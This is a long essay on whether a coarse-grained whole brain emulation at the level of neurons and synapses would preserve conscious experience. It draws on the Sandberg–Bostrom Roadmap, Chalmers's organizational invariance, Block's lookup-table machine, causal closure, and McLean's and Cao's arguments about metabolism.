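# Whether whole brain emulation at a coarse grain would preserve consciousness

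## What whole brain emulation is and what it would have to preserve

Whole brain emulation, popularly called uploading, is a proposed technology for making a computer model of one particular brain. Engineers would measure the brain's structure, build a model from the measurements and run it, hoping that it then does what the brain would have done. Most later work starts from the account in Sandberg and Bostrom's technical report *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). The report, which later writers call the Roadmap, grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford on brain scanning, computing and neuroscience.

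Any coarse-grained emulation leaves out most of what is physically in a brain. A human brain has tens of billions of neurons (the cells that carry its signals) and more than 100 trillion synapses (the junctions where one neuron acts on another), and each of these contains many proteins, ions and smaller molecules. A practical model would probably keep the neurons and synapses and drop much of the rest. Would such a model have experiences, and would they be the ones the brain would have had?

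### From tissue to a running model

According to *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025), the most foreseeable route to whole brain emulation starts with microscopy. Technicians chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice, usually with an electron microscope. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. So far, complete connectomes exist only for small animals such as worms and fruit flies.

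A connectome records only anatomy, so to make it run, modellers must also specify how strongly each synapse acts, how readily each cell fires, and how all of this changes from moment to moment. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) points out that electron microscope images show very little of the molecular make-up on which these values depend. Modellers must therefore infer them from the anatomy, recordings of living brains or additional chemical labelling. The computer then steps the model forward in time while a simulated or robotic body supplies its inputs and carries out its outputs.

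This procedure doesn't require a theory of the mind. Sandberg and Bostrom suppose that a list of the parts and the local rules for updating them would be enough, and they add that someone could know all of this without understanding how the parts produce consciousness. So a team could build a working emulation without learning whether it feels anything.

The word "emulation" comes from computer science and is stricter than "simulation". A simulation has to get the outward results right, whereas an emulation has to get them right by reproducing the internal causes. Linssen and Koene compare forecasting the weather by extrapolating from the temperature and rainfall of previous days with forecasting it by modelling the currents of the atmosphere. Both methods may give a good forecast for tomorrow, but only the second works the way the weather does, and one would expect it to cope better with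 conditions it was never fitted to. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model that has learned from someone's diary and could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

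Sandberg and Bostrom also put the distinction in symbols. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t, I its input and O(t) its output. The brain then follows two rules:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

O(t) = g(x(t))

A brain can be described by a rule f that takes it from one state to the next and a rule g that turns its state into outward behaviour. A model has its own states, with corresponding rules F and G. It simulates the brain if, given the same inputs and nearly the same starting state, it produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, its states can be paired one-to-one with the brain's so that F is the same rule as f. This extra condition excludes a model whose inner workings are wrong but whose G is chosen to compensate for them.

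Taken literally, the definition is too strict. In a chaotic system, tiny differences grow until two copies diverge, and a network of as few as three neurons can be chaotic. But brains are noisy, and people think coherently despite the noise. The Roadmap uses a looser standard, which is that the model's errors should be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the emulation does only what the original might have done.

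A bigger difficulty is that f is a rule for changing x, so someone first has to decide what x includes. It could be the firing of each neuron, the voltage along each of its branches, or the concentration of every protein. The standard definitions leave this open. Sandberg and Bostrom speak of causal dynamics "at some suitable level of description", Zanichelli and colleagues of "a chosen level of biophysical detail", and *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, of "a relevant level of grain". Which level is suitable or relevant depends on the purpose. A level good enough for predicting what a person will say may or may not be good enough for the emulation to be conscious.

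### Eleven levels of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted their levels from a scheme that John Fiala, a participant in the workshop, had proposed. The levels are numbered from the coarsest description to the finest, and from level 4 to level 10 each level keeps what the previous one has and adds something to it.

| Level | What the model represents | Coarse or fine |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI | Coarse |
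| 2. Brain region connectivity | Brain areas as modules, and the links between them | Coarse |
| 3. Analog network population model | Groups of neurons and their average activity over time | Coarse |
| 4. Spiking neural network | The firing of neurons and the changing states of synapses | Coarse |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents and voltages in parts of cells | Borderline |
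| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters | Fine |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and gene expression | Fine |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together into larger units | Fine |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where those units sit inside the cell | Fine |
| 10. Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of individual molecules | Fine |
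| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules | Fine |

"Coarse" here means that the model's variables are at about the level of neurons and synapses, or above, and that it leaves out molecular detail. Levels 1 to 4 clearly qualify. Level 5 could be classified either way. Neuron models ordinarily include voltages and currents, but ion channels are proteins, so a model that tracks their states includes some molecular detail.

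In an informal poll, workshop participants roughly agreed that emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two were more hopeful about coarser models, and two thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary, at least at first. Fiala thought that a model needs at least level 4 to capture what is specific to one brain, and probably level 6 or finer to capture everything that ion channels, signalling molecules inside the cell and random synaptic transmission contribute to the brain's computations. If he is right about the minimum, levels 1 to 3 are too coarse to model a particular person, and the case worth arguing about is level 4, perhaps with some of level 5.

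I would not put much weight on a show of hands from 2007 as evidence of what experience requires, especially since theory of mind was off the workshop's agenda. Researchers have not settled the matter since. In the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?*, Jeffrey Brown, an MIT doctoral student who works on wiring diagrams, says there is no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means.

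There will still be strong pressure to use coarse models, because the computing power and data a model needs rise quickly as one moves down the table. But high-level models require a deeper understanding of what brain areas compute. Linssen and Koene expect operators to choose different compromises between fidelity and cost, and to offer several versions of the same service. A customer might then have to choose between a cheap emulation and a detailed one without knowing whether the difference affects experience.

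### What would count as success

The Roadmap's success criteria are separate from its levels of detail. The lowest criteria require a parts list (1a), a complete scan (1b) and a database that combines the two (2). A "functional brain emulation" (3) produces brain activity of the right general kind, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. A "species generic" emulation (4) shows the full range of human behaviour and learning. An "individual brain emulation" (5) is more like the original brain than like any other, and keeps most of that brain's memories and skills.

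Then come three achievements that share a number.

- **6a, social role-fit emulation.** The emulation can take up some human role, such as a job. In the limiting case it passes a personalized Turing test: people who knew the original cannot tell which of the two is answering them.
- **6b, mind emulation.** The emulation has subjective mental states of the same kind as the emulated brain would have produced.
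- **6c, personal identity emulation.** The emulation is a continuation of the original mind, either as literally the same person or as a survivor of that person.

So behaving like the person, having experiences and being the person are three separate entries. Sandberg and Bostrom say it is not obvious how the three relate, or how far meeting criteria 4 and 5 would also achieve them. They set all three aside and concentrate on the rest. Zanichelli and colleagues and Linssen and Koene also set consciousness aside.

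The criteria also rest on different assumptions. According to the Roadmap, those up to 6a need no strong metaphysics, because they can be judged by whether the model behaves like the person. Criterion 6b needs multiple realizability, the thesis that physically different things can be in the same mental state. Better microscopes will not remove this dependence on philosophical assumptions. Randal Koene, who has worked on emulation for many years, writes in *From Structure to Self* (2025) that the criteria for preserving subjective experience, and the tests for it, depend heavily on what one assumes in the philosophy of mind.

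### Consciousness, physicalism and functionalism

"Consciousness" here means phenomenal consciousness, which philosophers usually explain with Thomas Nagel's phrase that a creature is conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature. There is presumably something it is like to be a bat finding its way by echo, even if humans cannot imagine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on consciousness separates this sense from wakefulness, self-awareness and "access consciousness", which is the availability of information for guiding what an organism does. An emulation that processed information as the brain does would have access consciousness more or less by construction. The dispute is over whether it would also have phenomenal consciousness. In *Concepts of Consciousness*, Ned Block includes thoughts, wants and emotions in phenomenal consciousness along with sensations,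 and observes that hearing a sound from the left is a different experience from hearing it from the right.

Physicalism is the view that experience is wholly physical, or that the physical facts necessitate it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001) illustrates this with an example from David Lewis. A dot-matrix picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but it consists only of dots, and two pictures cannot differ in symmetry unless their dots differ somewhere. Likewise, if physicalism is true, a world that physically matched ours exactly would match it in every other respect, including experiences. This claim applies only to exact physical duplicates. A coarse emulation is a computer running a program, which is physically very different from a brain, so we cannot tell from physicalism alone what it would feel.

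Functionalism makes the more specific claim that a mental state is defined by its role, meaning its causal relations to inputs, other mental states and behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple account of pain as the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce distress, a wish to be rid of it, and wincing or moaning. On this account, anything with a state in that role is in pain, whether it is made of neurons or silicon. Computational functionalism is the narrower thesis that the roles that matter are computational. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) attributes a good deal of confusion to conflating the two, and distinguishes at least five varieties of functionalism by the level of organization each treats as critical for consciousness. A convinced functionalist can therefore still think that a level 4 model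 omits some of the organization on which experience depends.

Opponents of functionalism often hold a biological view, which the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes in *Mind Uploading* as the view that consciousness is essentially biological, so no upload could have it, however closely it matched the original brain. Chalmers himself leans towards functionalism. He begins by noting that we don't know how neurons produce experience any more than we know how silicon could.

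### Which claim is in dispute

The claim that an emulation would preserve consciousness can mean more than one thing. The weakest version is that the emulation has some kind of experience. A stronger version is that it has the same experience the brain would have had in the corresponding state with the same inputs. (The comparison is with what the brain would have experienced because an emulation and a surviving original would soon lead different lives.) Criterion 6b combines these claims, but an emulation could satisfy only the weaker one. For example, it might have an experience when it looks at a tomato, but not the one the person would have had. Chalmers likewise notes that the stronger claim does not follow immediately from the weaker and needs its own argument.

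The remaining claim, that the emulation is the same person as the original, can be set aside. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin has the same organization and the same kinds of experience, but if Chalmers were killed and the twin survived, Chalmers would still be dead. Two beings can therefore share their organization and kinds of experience without being the same person. Someone deciding whether to undergo destructive scanning would need a view about personal identity, but we can ask what an emulation experiences without one.

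Whether a real emulation would have experiences depends on the actual laws of nature, including any laws that connect experience to physical systems. Chalmers grants that a perfect emulation with no inner life, which philosophers call a zombie, is logically possible. He also thinks that people living alongside partly uploaded friends and relatives would find this possibility very hard to take seriously. These positions are compatible because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* explains, one thing can depend on another as a matter of logic, of metaphysical necessity or of actual causal laws. We can conceive of a stone falling upwards without learning anything about gravity, and in the same way, conceiving of a zombie doesn't settle whether a real emulation would have experiences.

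Whether a coarse-grained emulation would preserve consciousness depends on three questions. First, can a model at about the level of neurons and synapses match what the brain does, or do differences in the omitted detail keep changing the outcome? Second, if it can match the brain, would that be enough for experience, and for the same experience? Third, if it would not be enough, could anyone tell? Sandberg and Bostrom expect that enough apparent success with emulation would be persuasive evidence that minds can run on different hardware. But an emulation that reproduces everything a person says will also reproduce the person's sincere-sounding reports of being conscious, and it is unclear how strong those reports would be as evidence.

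## Functional equivalence and the grain of a description

To say that an emulation matches a brain is usually to say that the two have the same functional organization, meaning the same pattern of causal dependence among their parts, whatever the parts are made of. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, makes this precise. To specify a functional organization, one states:

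1. how many components the system has;
2. which states each component can be in;
3. how the next state of each component depends on the previous states of all the components and on the inputs, and how the outputs depend on the components' states.

The specification includes nothing else, so a component could be a neuron, a silicon chip or a person following instructions. A physical system realizes the organization if it divides into the right number of parts, each with the right number of states, and the parts affect one another as the specification requires.

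The definition doesn't specify how finely to divide the system. Chalmers points out that the two hemispheres of a brain probably realize a simple organization with two components, if one picks suitable states for them. The same brain also has an organization whose components are neurons and another whose components are molecules, and all of these descriptions can be true at once. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, compares this with the machine on his desk, which runs a text editor and a clock program at the same time. Whether a system has a given organization is an objective matter, but no single organization is *the* organization of the system.

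A claim that two systems are functionally equivalent must specify a grain, just as a claim that two journeys are equally long must specify whether that means to the nearest hour or the nearest second. Equivalence at some grain is also very easy to achieve. Any object can be described as one component with one state, and at that grain a brain and a teapot are equivalent. According to Ruffini, in *Consciousness Is Not Computation*, one system computes another when coarse versions of the two change over time in exactly the same way. By this definition, a computer that solves the equations for ocean currents computes the ocean, and the ocean also computes the computer. Ruffini accepts that everything that evolves in time computes something, and thinks the interesting question is what kind of computation it is.

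Chalmers calls two systems functional isomorphs only if they have the same organization at a fine enough grain and are in corresponding states at the time in question. The second condition rules out his sleeping twin, who might have the same components and dependencies as he does but wouldn't share his experiences.

### When a coarse model is good enough

Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition of emulation pairs the model's states one-to-one with the brain's. If the brain's states include all its physical detail, a coarse emulation cannot satisfy this, because each state of the model corresponds to an enormous number of brain states that differ only in what the model omits. It can satisfy a weaker condition. As before, f is the rule that updates the brain's state x given its input I, but x now includes all the physical detail. Let C be the operation of coarsening, which might keep the firing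 of each neuron and the strength of each synapse and discard the rest. The model's rule, F, works only on coarse states. The model is good if, for every state and input that matters,

C(f(I, x)) ≈ F(I, C(x))

where ≈ means that the two sides differ by no more than a stated error. On the left, the brain runs for one step and then someone coarsens the result. On the right, someone coarsens the brain's state first and then runs the model. Complexity Explorer, the Santa Fe Institute's teaching site, describes these as two paths that lead to the same place if the modeller has done the job properly.

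If the two sides are exactly equal for one step from every state, they stay equal for any number of steps, since each step ends in a state from which the next can begin. This guarantee fails once some error is allowed, because errors may build up, though they may also cancel out. A claim that a model is accurate should therefore also state for how long.

The condition holds only if the discarded detail makes little or no difference to the future of what the model keeps. This property is called causal closure. *Emergence* (2025), a review, distinguishes the ability to predict a system using only coarse-level information from the ability to control it at that level. A programmer, for example, controls a computer without knowing where its electrons are. The two ideas are equivalent under the formal definitions in *Software in the natural world* (2024), so "causal closure" can cover both.

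Closure comes in degrees. *Dynamical independence* (Barnett and Seth, 2021) proposes an information-theoretic measure of how far a coarse variable falls short of having its own dynamical laws. Not every way of blurring the details can be expected to produce closure. *Detecting emergent processes in cellular automata with excess information* (2011) examines grids of cells that follow simple local rules, and reports that most ways of coarsening them capture their dynamics poorly.

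A team building an emulation would never have a full model of the brain to check it against. *Dynamical properties of coarse-grained linear SDEs* (2023) suggests a partial solution. In the linear, noisy systems it analyses, error grows with the degree of coarsening, and the disagreement between a moderately coarse model and a very coarse one sets a lower bound on the very coarse one's error. Brains aren't linear, so the theorem doesn't apply to them. But a team could model the same small circuit at levels 4 and 5 of the Roadmap's scale, and if the two models disagreed, at least one would be wrong.

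### The exact course and the typical course

A model of a brain might have to track that brain's exact course, predicting that the person will now say "Tuesday", or it might only have to behave as the brain typically would, saying something the person could well have said. Chalmers (2012) claims only the second for a digital simulation of a brain. He says the simulation may not do exactly what the original does on a given occasion, but it will do something the original might have done had its background noise been a little different. The Roadmap's looser standard also requires only typical behaviour.

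For this purpose, the condition above applies to probabilities. From the same coarse state, the model should move to each possible next state about as often as the brain would.

The looser aim seems right for consciousness. If random molecular jostling had gone differently in someone's brain this morning, they would have had slightly different thoughts today, but nobody thinks they would have been any less conscious. However, not everything a model leaves out is noise.

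### A cell with a hidden threshold

Suppose a cell fires when its input reaches a threshold, and a chemical inside the cell sets the threshold at either 0.3 or 0.7. A modeller who records only firing doesn't know about the chemical.

| Input | Threshold at 0.3 | Threshold at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Silent | Silent |
| 0.5 | Fires | Silent |
| 0.8 | Fires | Fires |

Two such cells that have both been silent and differ only in the chemical are in the same coarse state. If each receives an input of 0.5, one fires and the other doesn't. The model makes the same prediction for both, so it is wrong about one. At 0.2 and 0.8 it is right about both, and it would pass any test that avoided inputs between those values.

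Treating the difference as chance would not reproduce even the typical behaviour of a cell. If half of all such cells have the lower threshold, a model that fires with probability 1/2 at an input of 0.5 will be right on average. But suppose the chemical stays the same for an hour, during which the input of 0.5 arrives ten times. The real cell fires all ten times or not at all, while the random model usually fires about five times and gives an all-or-nothing result in only about one run in 500. The correct probability can also change when nothing in the model's own variables does. If a drug left nine cells in ten with the lower threshold, it would become 0.9. *Work, entropy production, and thermodynamics of information under protocol constraints* (2020) makes the general point that coarse dynamics are usually not closed, because they can depend on how the system is distributed over its fine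 states.

Adding one variable, with the values 0.3 and 0.7, fixes the model. The modeller doesn't have to represent any molecules, because this number captures the chemical's whole effect on firing. (A model could instead infer the threshold from how the cell responded to earlier inputs, but it would have to store those responses, and they would then serve as the extra variable.) The model also needs a rule for when the number changes. If the chemical depends on the cell's recent firing, the model already contains the information this rule requires. If it depends on a second hidden chemical, the modeller has to add a variable for that one too, and perhaps for a third. The example doesn't show how many such variables a model of a real neuron would need.

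### Three kinds of omitted detail

The effect of leaving the chemical out depends on the circuit around the cell. If the cell drives a muscle directly, the omission changes behaviour, because the muscle will sometimes contract in the model when it shouldn't, or fail to contract when it should.

If we call the cell A, we can add a second cell, B, which fires when the input is at least 0.3 and A stays silent. The muscle contracts if either cell fires. At an input of 0.5, the muscle contracts whatever A's threshold is, and the chemical determines only which cell passes on the signal. The chemical here changes internal processing but not behaviour, so a model that omits it can get every movement right and still be wrong about which cells fired.

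Finally, a different molecule could replace the chemical and set the same thresholds at the same times. Both cells would fire, and the muscle would contract, exactly when they would have before. A description at this grain omits only what the parts are made of.

Everyone would agree that an emulation is defective if it omits detail relevant to behaviour, and observers might notice the defect. Functionalists and defenders of the biological view disagree about whether the material of the parts matters. Functionalists can also disagree among themselves about whether detail that changes only internal processing matters. A description that merges cells A and B omits which of the two fires, and that is a fact about functional organization. *Questioning Computationalism*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the two functionalist camps "coarse-grained" and "fine-grained". Both hold that organization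 is what counts, but the fine-grained camp thinks more of the low-level biology belongs to it.

### Organizational invariance and its grain clause

Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance is the best-known principle linking functional organization to conscious experience. It holds that if a system has conscious experiences, any system with the same functional organization at a fine enough grain has qualitatively identical experiences. Chalmers proposes it as a law of the actual world and supports it with thought experiments in which silicon chips gradually replace neurons.

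Almost everything depends on what "fine enough" means. In the 1995 paper, Chalmers explains that the grain must be fine enough to determine the system's behavioural capacities and dispositions, meaning what it could and would do in various circumstances. He thinks the neural level is likely to suffice for the brain, and that a coarser level might also work. This requirement rules out the two-hemisphere description, which gives almost no information about how a person would act. Builders of emulations can also use it to decide how much detail is enough. If Chalmers is right about the neural level, a level 4 model keeps enough detail, provided that a computer running it actually has the organization that the model describes.

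The grain that fixes behaviour could be finer or coarser than the grain that fixes experience. It could be finer because some behaviour, such as the exact force with which someone presses a key, depends on details of nerves and muscles in the hand that probably contribute nothing to what the person feels. It could be coarser because a description that merges cells A and B still fixes every movement of the muscle, but would be too coarse to fix experience if experience depended on which of them had fired.

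Chalmers's answer relies on the fact that humans are disposed to talk and think about their experience. If experience could change greatly while dispositions stayed the same, a rational and attentive person could be unable to notice the change, which he finds very hard to believe. This is a reason to think that behaviour and experience vary together in creatures that can report on themselves. It has less force for differences too slight to notice, and it doesn't explain why behaviour should determine the grain.

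Chalmers states the clause more strictly in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, written in 1993, where the relevant level is one "fine enough to determine the causation of behavior". The merged description of A and B specifies what the muscle does but not which cell made it contract, so it satisfies the 1995 wording but not the 1993 wording. A level 4 model keeps A and B separate, but a level 3 model, which tracks the average activity of groups of neurons, might merge them.

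It is also unclear which dispositions count. *Questioning Computationalism* asks what would happen to a person with artificial neurons who fell ill or had an MRI scan. Such a person might well react differently from someone with ordinary neurons. If a model has to match these reactions, it will need the brain's metabolism and magnetic properties, and no coarse emulation will qualify. Counting only what arrives along the sensory nerves and leaves along the motor nerves would avoid this problem, but it would exclude influences such as coffee, which reaches the brain through the blood and affects what people say. Which grain fixes behaviour therefore depends on what we decide to count as an input.

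### The machine that looks up its answers

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* uses an imaginary machine to test how much we can conclude from behaviour. A large team of programmers writes out every sensible conversation that two people could type in an hour. They write the answers as Block's Aunt Bertha would give them, so that the answers have a consistent character. In one version, the conversations form a branching tree. For each sentence the questioner might type, the tree contains one reply, and below it a branch for everything the questioner might type next. The machine finds the branch that matches the conversation so far and prints the stored reply.

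The machine would reply sensibly for an hour to whatever anyone typed, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". Its programmers thought of every joke in advance, so the wit is theirs. He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. His claim is about intelligence, by which he means thought or reason, so applying it to consciousness takes a further step. That step is small, because searching a tape seems no more likely to produce feelings than thoughts.

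The grain clause may not exclude this machine if it requires only a description that fixes behaviour. We can describe Aunt Bertha's brain as a single component whose possible states are all the total states of the brain. If we ignore noise and count only typed sentences as inputs, this description fixes everything she would type. We can then match each point in the machine's tree with the state her brain would have reached after the same conversation. If the programmers have predicted her replies correctly, every step the machine takes mirrors a step in this description. The machine and her brain then have the same organization at that grain for one hour, and organizational invariance would imply that the machine has Aunt Bertha's experiences.

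Chalmers would not welcome this result. He allows that giant lookup tables may have no mentality, and he prefers descriptions with many components because only a system with many interacting parts can realize them. Aunt Bertha's neurons continually affect one another, and nothing in the tree corresponds to those neurons. The machine therefore isn't her isomorph at the neural level, or a counterexample to the principle at that level. But the requirement for the right internal parts is what excludes it, and we can't tell from the machine's behaviour how fine those parts need to be.

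Block considers the objection that the machine is physically impossible. If there are 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences and an hour's conversation contains a hundred sentences, the machine would have to store 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that the machine need only be logically possible, because he is arguing against a claim about the concept of intelligence. This reply is less effective against Chalmers, whose principle concerns what the laws of nature permit. Even so, an impossible machine can show that matching a system's behaviour is different from matching its organization.

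Block would not be satisfied with a finer grain either. He also imagines a computer that calculates the path of every particle in someone's body and uses the results to control a robot. The robot would behave exactly as that person does when doing philosophy, but Block thinks the computer would only be calculating the paths of particles. He says the same of a machine that tracks neurons. He objects to both machines because they calculate what a body or brain does, and more detail would not change that.

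### Whether a perfect duplicate makes sense

Everything so far has assumed that two systems in different materials can have exactly the same functional organization. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, doubts that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes sense, because he thinks functional similarity is a matter of degree. His simplest example is timing. How long a process takes and whether two processes happen together plainly matter to how a brain works. If one process takes a millisecond longer in the duplicate, he thinks the question of whether it is still a perfect duplicate is ill-posed. In the circuit above, B has to wait until A has either fired or failed to fire, so a signal that travels through B would presumably reach the muscle slightly later. Calling the behaviour "the same" meant ignoring that small difference.

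One reply is that systems can match exactly at a stated grain, just as two clocks can show the same minute while differing by several seconds. If a modeller records only whether each neuron fired in each millisecond, a brain and a model could have identical records. The reply works as long as the ignored differences stay below the grain. But a tiny delay can push a spike into the next millisecond, too late to combine with another spike, and then the records diverge. An exact match at a coarse grain will therefore last only if the level is closed, so the question again depends on the coarse-model condition.

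Chalmers has a different reply, which Godfrey-Smith reports in a footnote. Because of noise, a biological system's response can vary within a range. An artificial part whose response falls within that range does as well as the system itself reliably can, so a close approximation is as good as the original. Godfrey-Smith answers that neurons' own activity changes them, and that they never respond to the same stimulus twice in the same way. The rules governing their responses keep changing, and small differences compound over time, which comparing single responses won't reveal.

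Compounding alone doesn't defeat the noise reply, because a brain with different noise would also drift from its original course over the years and still be a normal brain. Godfrey-Smith's answer is stronger if the artificial system drifts in a way the brain would not, for instance because its synapses learn by a slightly different rule. Every response might then fall within the band while the system slowly became something the original would never have become.

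Godfrey-Smith's objection also exposes a gap in applying organizational invariance to a real emulation. The principle covers systems with the same organization, but an emulation's organization would only approximate the brain's. A defender must therefore add that small differences in organization make at most small differences to experience. Godfrey-Smith says something similar about the single millisecond, which he also counts as a difference in experience, though a tiny one. He expects the changes to add up as more of the brain is replaced. He concedes that the objection does not show that biological details matter, or that a present-day computer could not reproduce everything that matters much.

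## Whether the brain has a level below which detail can be left out

A coarse emulation can match a brain only if the brain has a level whose future depends very little on the detail below it. Sandberg and Bostrom call the assumption that such a level exists "scale separation". Processes that differ by orders of magnitude in size, energy or speed can become uncoupled, so a modeller can predict the large or slow ones without following the small or fast ones.

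A laser has a level below which detail can be left out. Its light comes from an enormous number of atoms interacting with an electromagnetic field, but equations that track only a few patterns of light predict its behaviour accurately. Computers also have such a level, so a program that emulates an old machine can track its bits and ignore its electric currents. Turbulent fluids lack one, and nobody can predict their large-scale motion without simulating the small-scale motion as well.

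It isn't obvious which of these the brain resembles. Sandberg and Bostrom mention an experiment in which stimulating a single neuron influenced an animal's decision about what it had sensed, so very small disturbances can sometimes change behaviour. This is a bigger problem for level 3 models, which keep only group averages, than for level 4 models, which would include that neuron.

The Roadmap discusses several places where a cut-off might lie. A simple rule for how strongly a synapse acts might replace the synapse's chemistry, or concentrations might replace individual molecules. The Roadmap considers a cut-off at the level of minicolumns (small vertical groups of neurons in the cortex) less likely. It considers one at the level of atoms likely, but using it would take an immense amount of computing. The Roadmap concludes that whole brain emulation is infeasible if the brain has no cut-off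 at all.

### What each level would cost to run

Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing needed to run a human brain in real time at each level. They multiplied the number of quantities in the model by the number of operations per update and the number of updates per second. At level 6, for example, the model includes 10^18 metabolite concentrations. If each update takes 1,000 operations and each concentration is updated 10,000 times a second, the total is 10^25 operations per second.

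The last column gives the years in which they expected $1 million to buy enough processing power. The earlier year follows the trend in supercomputers and the later one the trend in ordinary computers.

| Level | Memory (terabytes) | Operations per second | Earliest year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Analog network population model | 50 | 10^15 | 2008 to 2023 |
| 4. Spiking neural network | 8,000 | 10^18 | 2019 to 2042 |
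| 5. Electrophysiology | 10,000 | 10^22 | 2033 to 2068 |
| 6. Metabolome | 10^6 | 10^25 | 2044 to 2087 |
| 7. Proteome | 10^7 | 10^26 | 2048 to 2093 |
| 8. States of protein complexes | 10^8 | 10^27 | 2052 to 2100 |
| 9. Distribution of complexes | 10^9 | 10^30 | 2063 to 2119 |
| 10. Single molecules | 3.1 × 10^14 | 10^43 | 2111 to 2201 |

These figures are rough, and their authors call them debatable. (The inputs listed for level 4 multiply to 10^19, ten times the printed total.) The years assume that computers keep improving at the rate they did before 2008. Still, the differences between levels are so large that an error of a factor of ten or a hundred hardly matters. Moving from level 4 to level 5 multiplies the processing by about 10,000, and adding metabolites multiplies it by another 1,000. A model of every molecule would need 10^25 times as much processing as a level 4 model. Any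 practical emulation will therefore have to leave out individual molecules, but it might be able to include some metabolites by using much more processing.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected processing to be a more serious obstacle than memory. More recently, Zanichelli and colleagues found that for mammalian brains the main hardware limits are memory and how fast processors exchange data. They estimate that a mouse brain made of simple model neurons needs about 10^14 operations per second and one to two terabytes of memory. A single modern graphics processor can calculate that fast, but the most memory any of them has is 288 gigabytes.

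### McLean's three conditions

McLean (2024), in *Is the mind a program?*, argues that the brain probably has no suitable cut-off below which detail can be left out. He argues against what he calls practical computational functionalism, the claim that a coarse-grained simulation of a brain would cause the same conscious experience as that brain, even if the simulation ran at normal speed on an ordinary digital computer small enough to fit on the Earth. He leaves the "theoretical" claim, that a simulation of arbitrarily high fidelity would be conscious, for another post.

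McLean assumes for the sake of argument that the physics of the brain encodes every detail of a person's experience. The practical claim then requires a level of description that meets three conditions:

- It is simple enough for such a computer to run.
- It is causally closed, needing no help from lower-level detail.
- It encodes all the details of the experience.

All three conditions are hard to meet at once. A description that includes only the firing of neurons is simple, and McLean thinks it plausibly captures everything about the mind. But if other things in the brain affect firing, the modeller has to add them to restore closure, and each addition makes the description less simple. McLean allows that the conditions come in degrees, but he thinks the best available description of the brain meets them less well than people tend to assume.

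McLean's first reason is evolutionary. Engineers separate software from hardware so that the same program can run on different machines, but a brain never has to run another brain's program. He says learning doesn't count as installing new software, just as visiting a new website doesn't change the browser. Separation also uses more energy. McLean says that neuromorphic computers, whose hardware is more closely tied to what they compute, can be 10,000 times more efficient than conventional chips. Natural selection also builds new mechanisms out of existing ones. He compares this process to a hurried programmer adding a feature by inserting lines all over the existing code, until no part can change without affecting the others.

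This is a reason not to expect a clean design, but natural selection would also have favored brains that are insensitive to some of their details. Molecules jostle at random, and an animal whose decisions depended on the position of each one would behave erratically. Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, quotes a related point from the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta. Living systems keep working despite constant disturbance, so the patterns that matter may appear only in a coarser description, just as a tornado keeps its spiral shape while the air in it changes. Cao is less confident that such descriptions of the brain exist. The argument from natural selection also applies best to random detail. Cells regulate many of their chemicals, and a regulated chemical could easily have evolved into a signal.

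### From a molecule of ATP to a spike

McLean takes his main empirical evidence from Cao, who argues that the brain's metabolism and its information processing can't be separated. If so, only materials much like the brain's own may be able to perform all of its functions. Cao does not dispute Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance, which she notes could be true even if only a biological brain could have the brain's organization.

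ATP is a good example because it looks like something a modeller could ignore. It is the molecule that carries energy around inside cells, and one would expect a model of thinking to need it about as much as a model of chess needs the electricity bill. But in a passage that McLean quotes, Cao describes several ways in which ATP affects signalling. One of them works inside the neuron:

1. The neuron breaks down some of its ATP to make a smaller molecule, cyclic AMP.
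2. Cyclic AMP helps to control how much calcium the neuron releases from its internal stores.
3. Calcium affects how much neurotransmitter the neuron releases at its synapses when it fires.
4. The amount of neurotransmitter affects the voltage of the receiving neuron, and so whether that neuron fires.

Cyclic AMP also alters the effects of several neurotransmitters, and in less than a second it can change how a neuron responds to its next input.

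ATP also acts outside neurons, where it breaks down into adenosine. Adenosine makes neurons less likely to fire and seems to be one of the main causes of the need for sleep that builds up while we are awake. Astrocytes, a type of glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells), use ATP to pass waves of calcium to one another. These waves can change the activity of nearby neurons. Cao cites work on fruit flies in which astrocytes directly controlled startle responses and movement towards or away from chemicals.

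In this passage, McLean gives four ways that changes in ATP could affect firing and one way, through the need for sleep, that they affect experience. He doubts that a modeller could replace ATP with its average level without losing accuracy. Adding ATP to the model might not be enough, because ATP's movement depends on electromagnetic fields, ion channels and temperature. The model would again fail to be closed unless it included these too, which would make it still more complicated.

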